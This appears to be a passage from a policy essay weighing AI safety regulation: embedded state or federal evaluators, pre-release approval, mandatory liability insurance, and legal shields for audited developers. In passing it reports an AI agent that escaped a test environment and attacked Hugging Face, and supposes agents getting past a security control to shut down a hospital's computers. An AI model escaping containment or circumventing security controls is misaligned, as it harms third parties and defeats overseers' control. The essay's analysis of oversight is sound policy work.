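*The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), a summary from the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, describes a bill that would place "state-assigned embedded evaluators" at developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes them as independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried this voluntarily, but the bill would make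 it compulsory and would no longer let companies pick the evaluators. The summary doesn't mention who would pay the evaluators, which matters nearly as much as who chooses them.

The evaluators would have more to check than an outsider has under SB 53. A developer would still have to publish a framework and follow it, but would also have to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. An embedded evaluator could compare the assessment, the test results and the framework, and ask the staff about anything that didn't match. If a company started using a model in March and dated the assessment April, the evaluator could notice within days, while an Illinois auditor might find it a year later.

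Incident reports would have to arrive within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Bauer-Kahan's office argues it's unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about them came from the companies' own announcements. An on-site evaluator could learn of an incident even if the company decided it didn't have to be reported.

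The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. According to Newsweek, these could include orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. The office would need technical staff to use this power well, because a mistaken order could shut down a model that millions of people rely on and a late order might be useless.

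In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the bill would cover models trained with 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and would treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. He strongly endorses the bill, assuming its authors fix some technical problems.

A companion bill, SB 27, would make developers report every month how they divide their computing power between research, customers and reducing risk, with independent verification. This is much easier to audit than safety because an auditor can check the reported figures against computing records, as a financial auditor checks sales, without deciding how dangerous the model is.

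### Government evaluators and approval in advance

The SAFE AI Act would also put evaluators inside companies, but they would work for the federal government. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the plan on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). According to Transformer, most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

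Using government employees as auditors removes the conflict over fees, because they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. But the government may not be able to match the industry's salaries, and an evaluator who hopes to work at the company later has a reason to be lenient. A president could also tell the agency to go easy on a favored company. Private evaluators whom the government assigns would be somewhat better protected from political orders, but they could also be lenient in the hope of a job at the company.

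Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the evidence about a model's safety were unclear, the developer would have to wait until the government was satisfied, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow the release unless the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk.

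Prior approval gives developers a strong reason to produce good evidence, since missing evidence delays the product. It also gives the government a great deal of power over a few companies, and a slow approval office could delay safe and useful models. Approval at release would miss dangers that arise earlier. The agent that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, so a rule that applied only at release might not have prevented the attack.

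Schiff seems to want both approval and monitoring. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Approval works better with such monitors, because an official who sees only the developer's application has to take most of it on trust.

### Mandatory insurance instead of auditors

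AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. The developer could still choose its insurer, but an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims, whereas an independent verification organization gets its fee whether or not its assessment is right. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse to cover the worst ones.

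This should work well for moderate losses. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a developer's agents do $2 billion of damage to other companies' computers. The insurer's expected cost is $20 million a year. A $5 million monitoring system that halved the risk would reduce that cost by $10 million a year, so the insurer would insist on one.

The incentive nearly disappears for the largest losses. Suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster, and the insurer has $10 billion in capital. The expected damage to society is $1 billion a year. But the insurer can't lose more than its capital, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, or 1% of the total. A $50 million safety measure that halved this risk would save society $500 million a year but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer wouldn't ask for it.

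Several insurers could share the risk, and the government could cover losses above a limit. Both would help victims get paid. But government cover restores the incentive only if the government charges the developer a price that reflects the risk, and an official would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to set that price. Insurers also base their prices on past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes.

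Liability insurance also pays only when the developer is legally responsible. If a court blamed an attack on a hacker rather than on the company whose model the hacker used, the insurer would owe nothing. According to Transformer, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would give insurers more reason to care about loss of control. An insurance requirement would also have to forbid policies that exclude catastrophes, or developers could buy cheap policies that don't cover the harms the law is meant to address.

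Insurance would complement an audit well, especially for smaller incidents, but it would be a poor replacement for one when the danger is mass casualties. An insurer could also use the audit report to set its premiums, and it would complain if the report was useless.

### Should a good audit protect a developer in court?

According to the essay, certification under Connecticut's pilot would help a company in court without shielding it completely. The earlier version of SB 813 would have given companies more protection. The argument for such protection is that it offsets the legal risks of giving outsiders access, which gives companies a reason to volunteer.

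That argument works only while the audit is optional. If the law already requires one, as it does in Illinois, the government gains nothing by offering protection in return.

Full protection also makes the conflict of interest worse. An audit that saves a company from a billion-dollar lawsuit is worth far more to it than one that only satisfies a regulator, so the company has more reason to look for a lenient auditor. Full protection also weakens the incentive to fix anything the auditor missed. Suppose an IVO certifies a developer in January. In March, the company's own monitoring shows that its agents can get past a security control, but the company doesn't fix the weakness. If an agent uses it in May to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital gets no compensation from the developer under a full shield.

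A better rule would let the company use the certificate in court as evidence that it had been careful, and let the hospital respond with the March records. The certificate would count as evidence only for the risks the auditor had examined, and only if the developer had given the auditor everything it asked for. A company that kept its promises and fixed its problems would still benefit. Congress should be especially wary of combining a full shield for developers with the FRONTIER Act's immunity for IVOs, because the hospital would then have nobody to sue.
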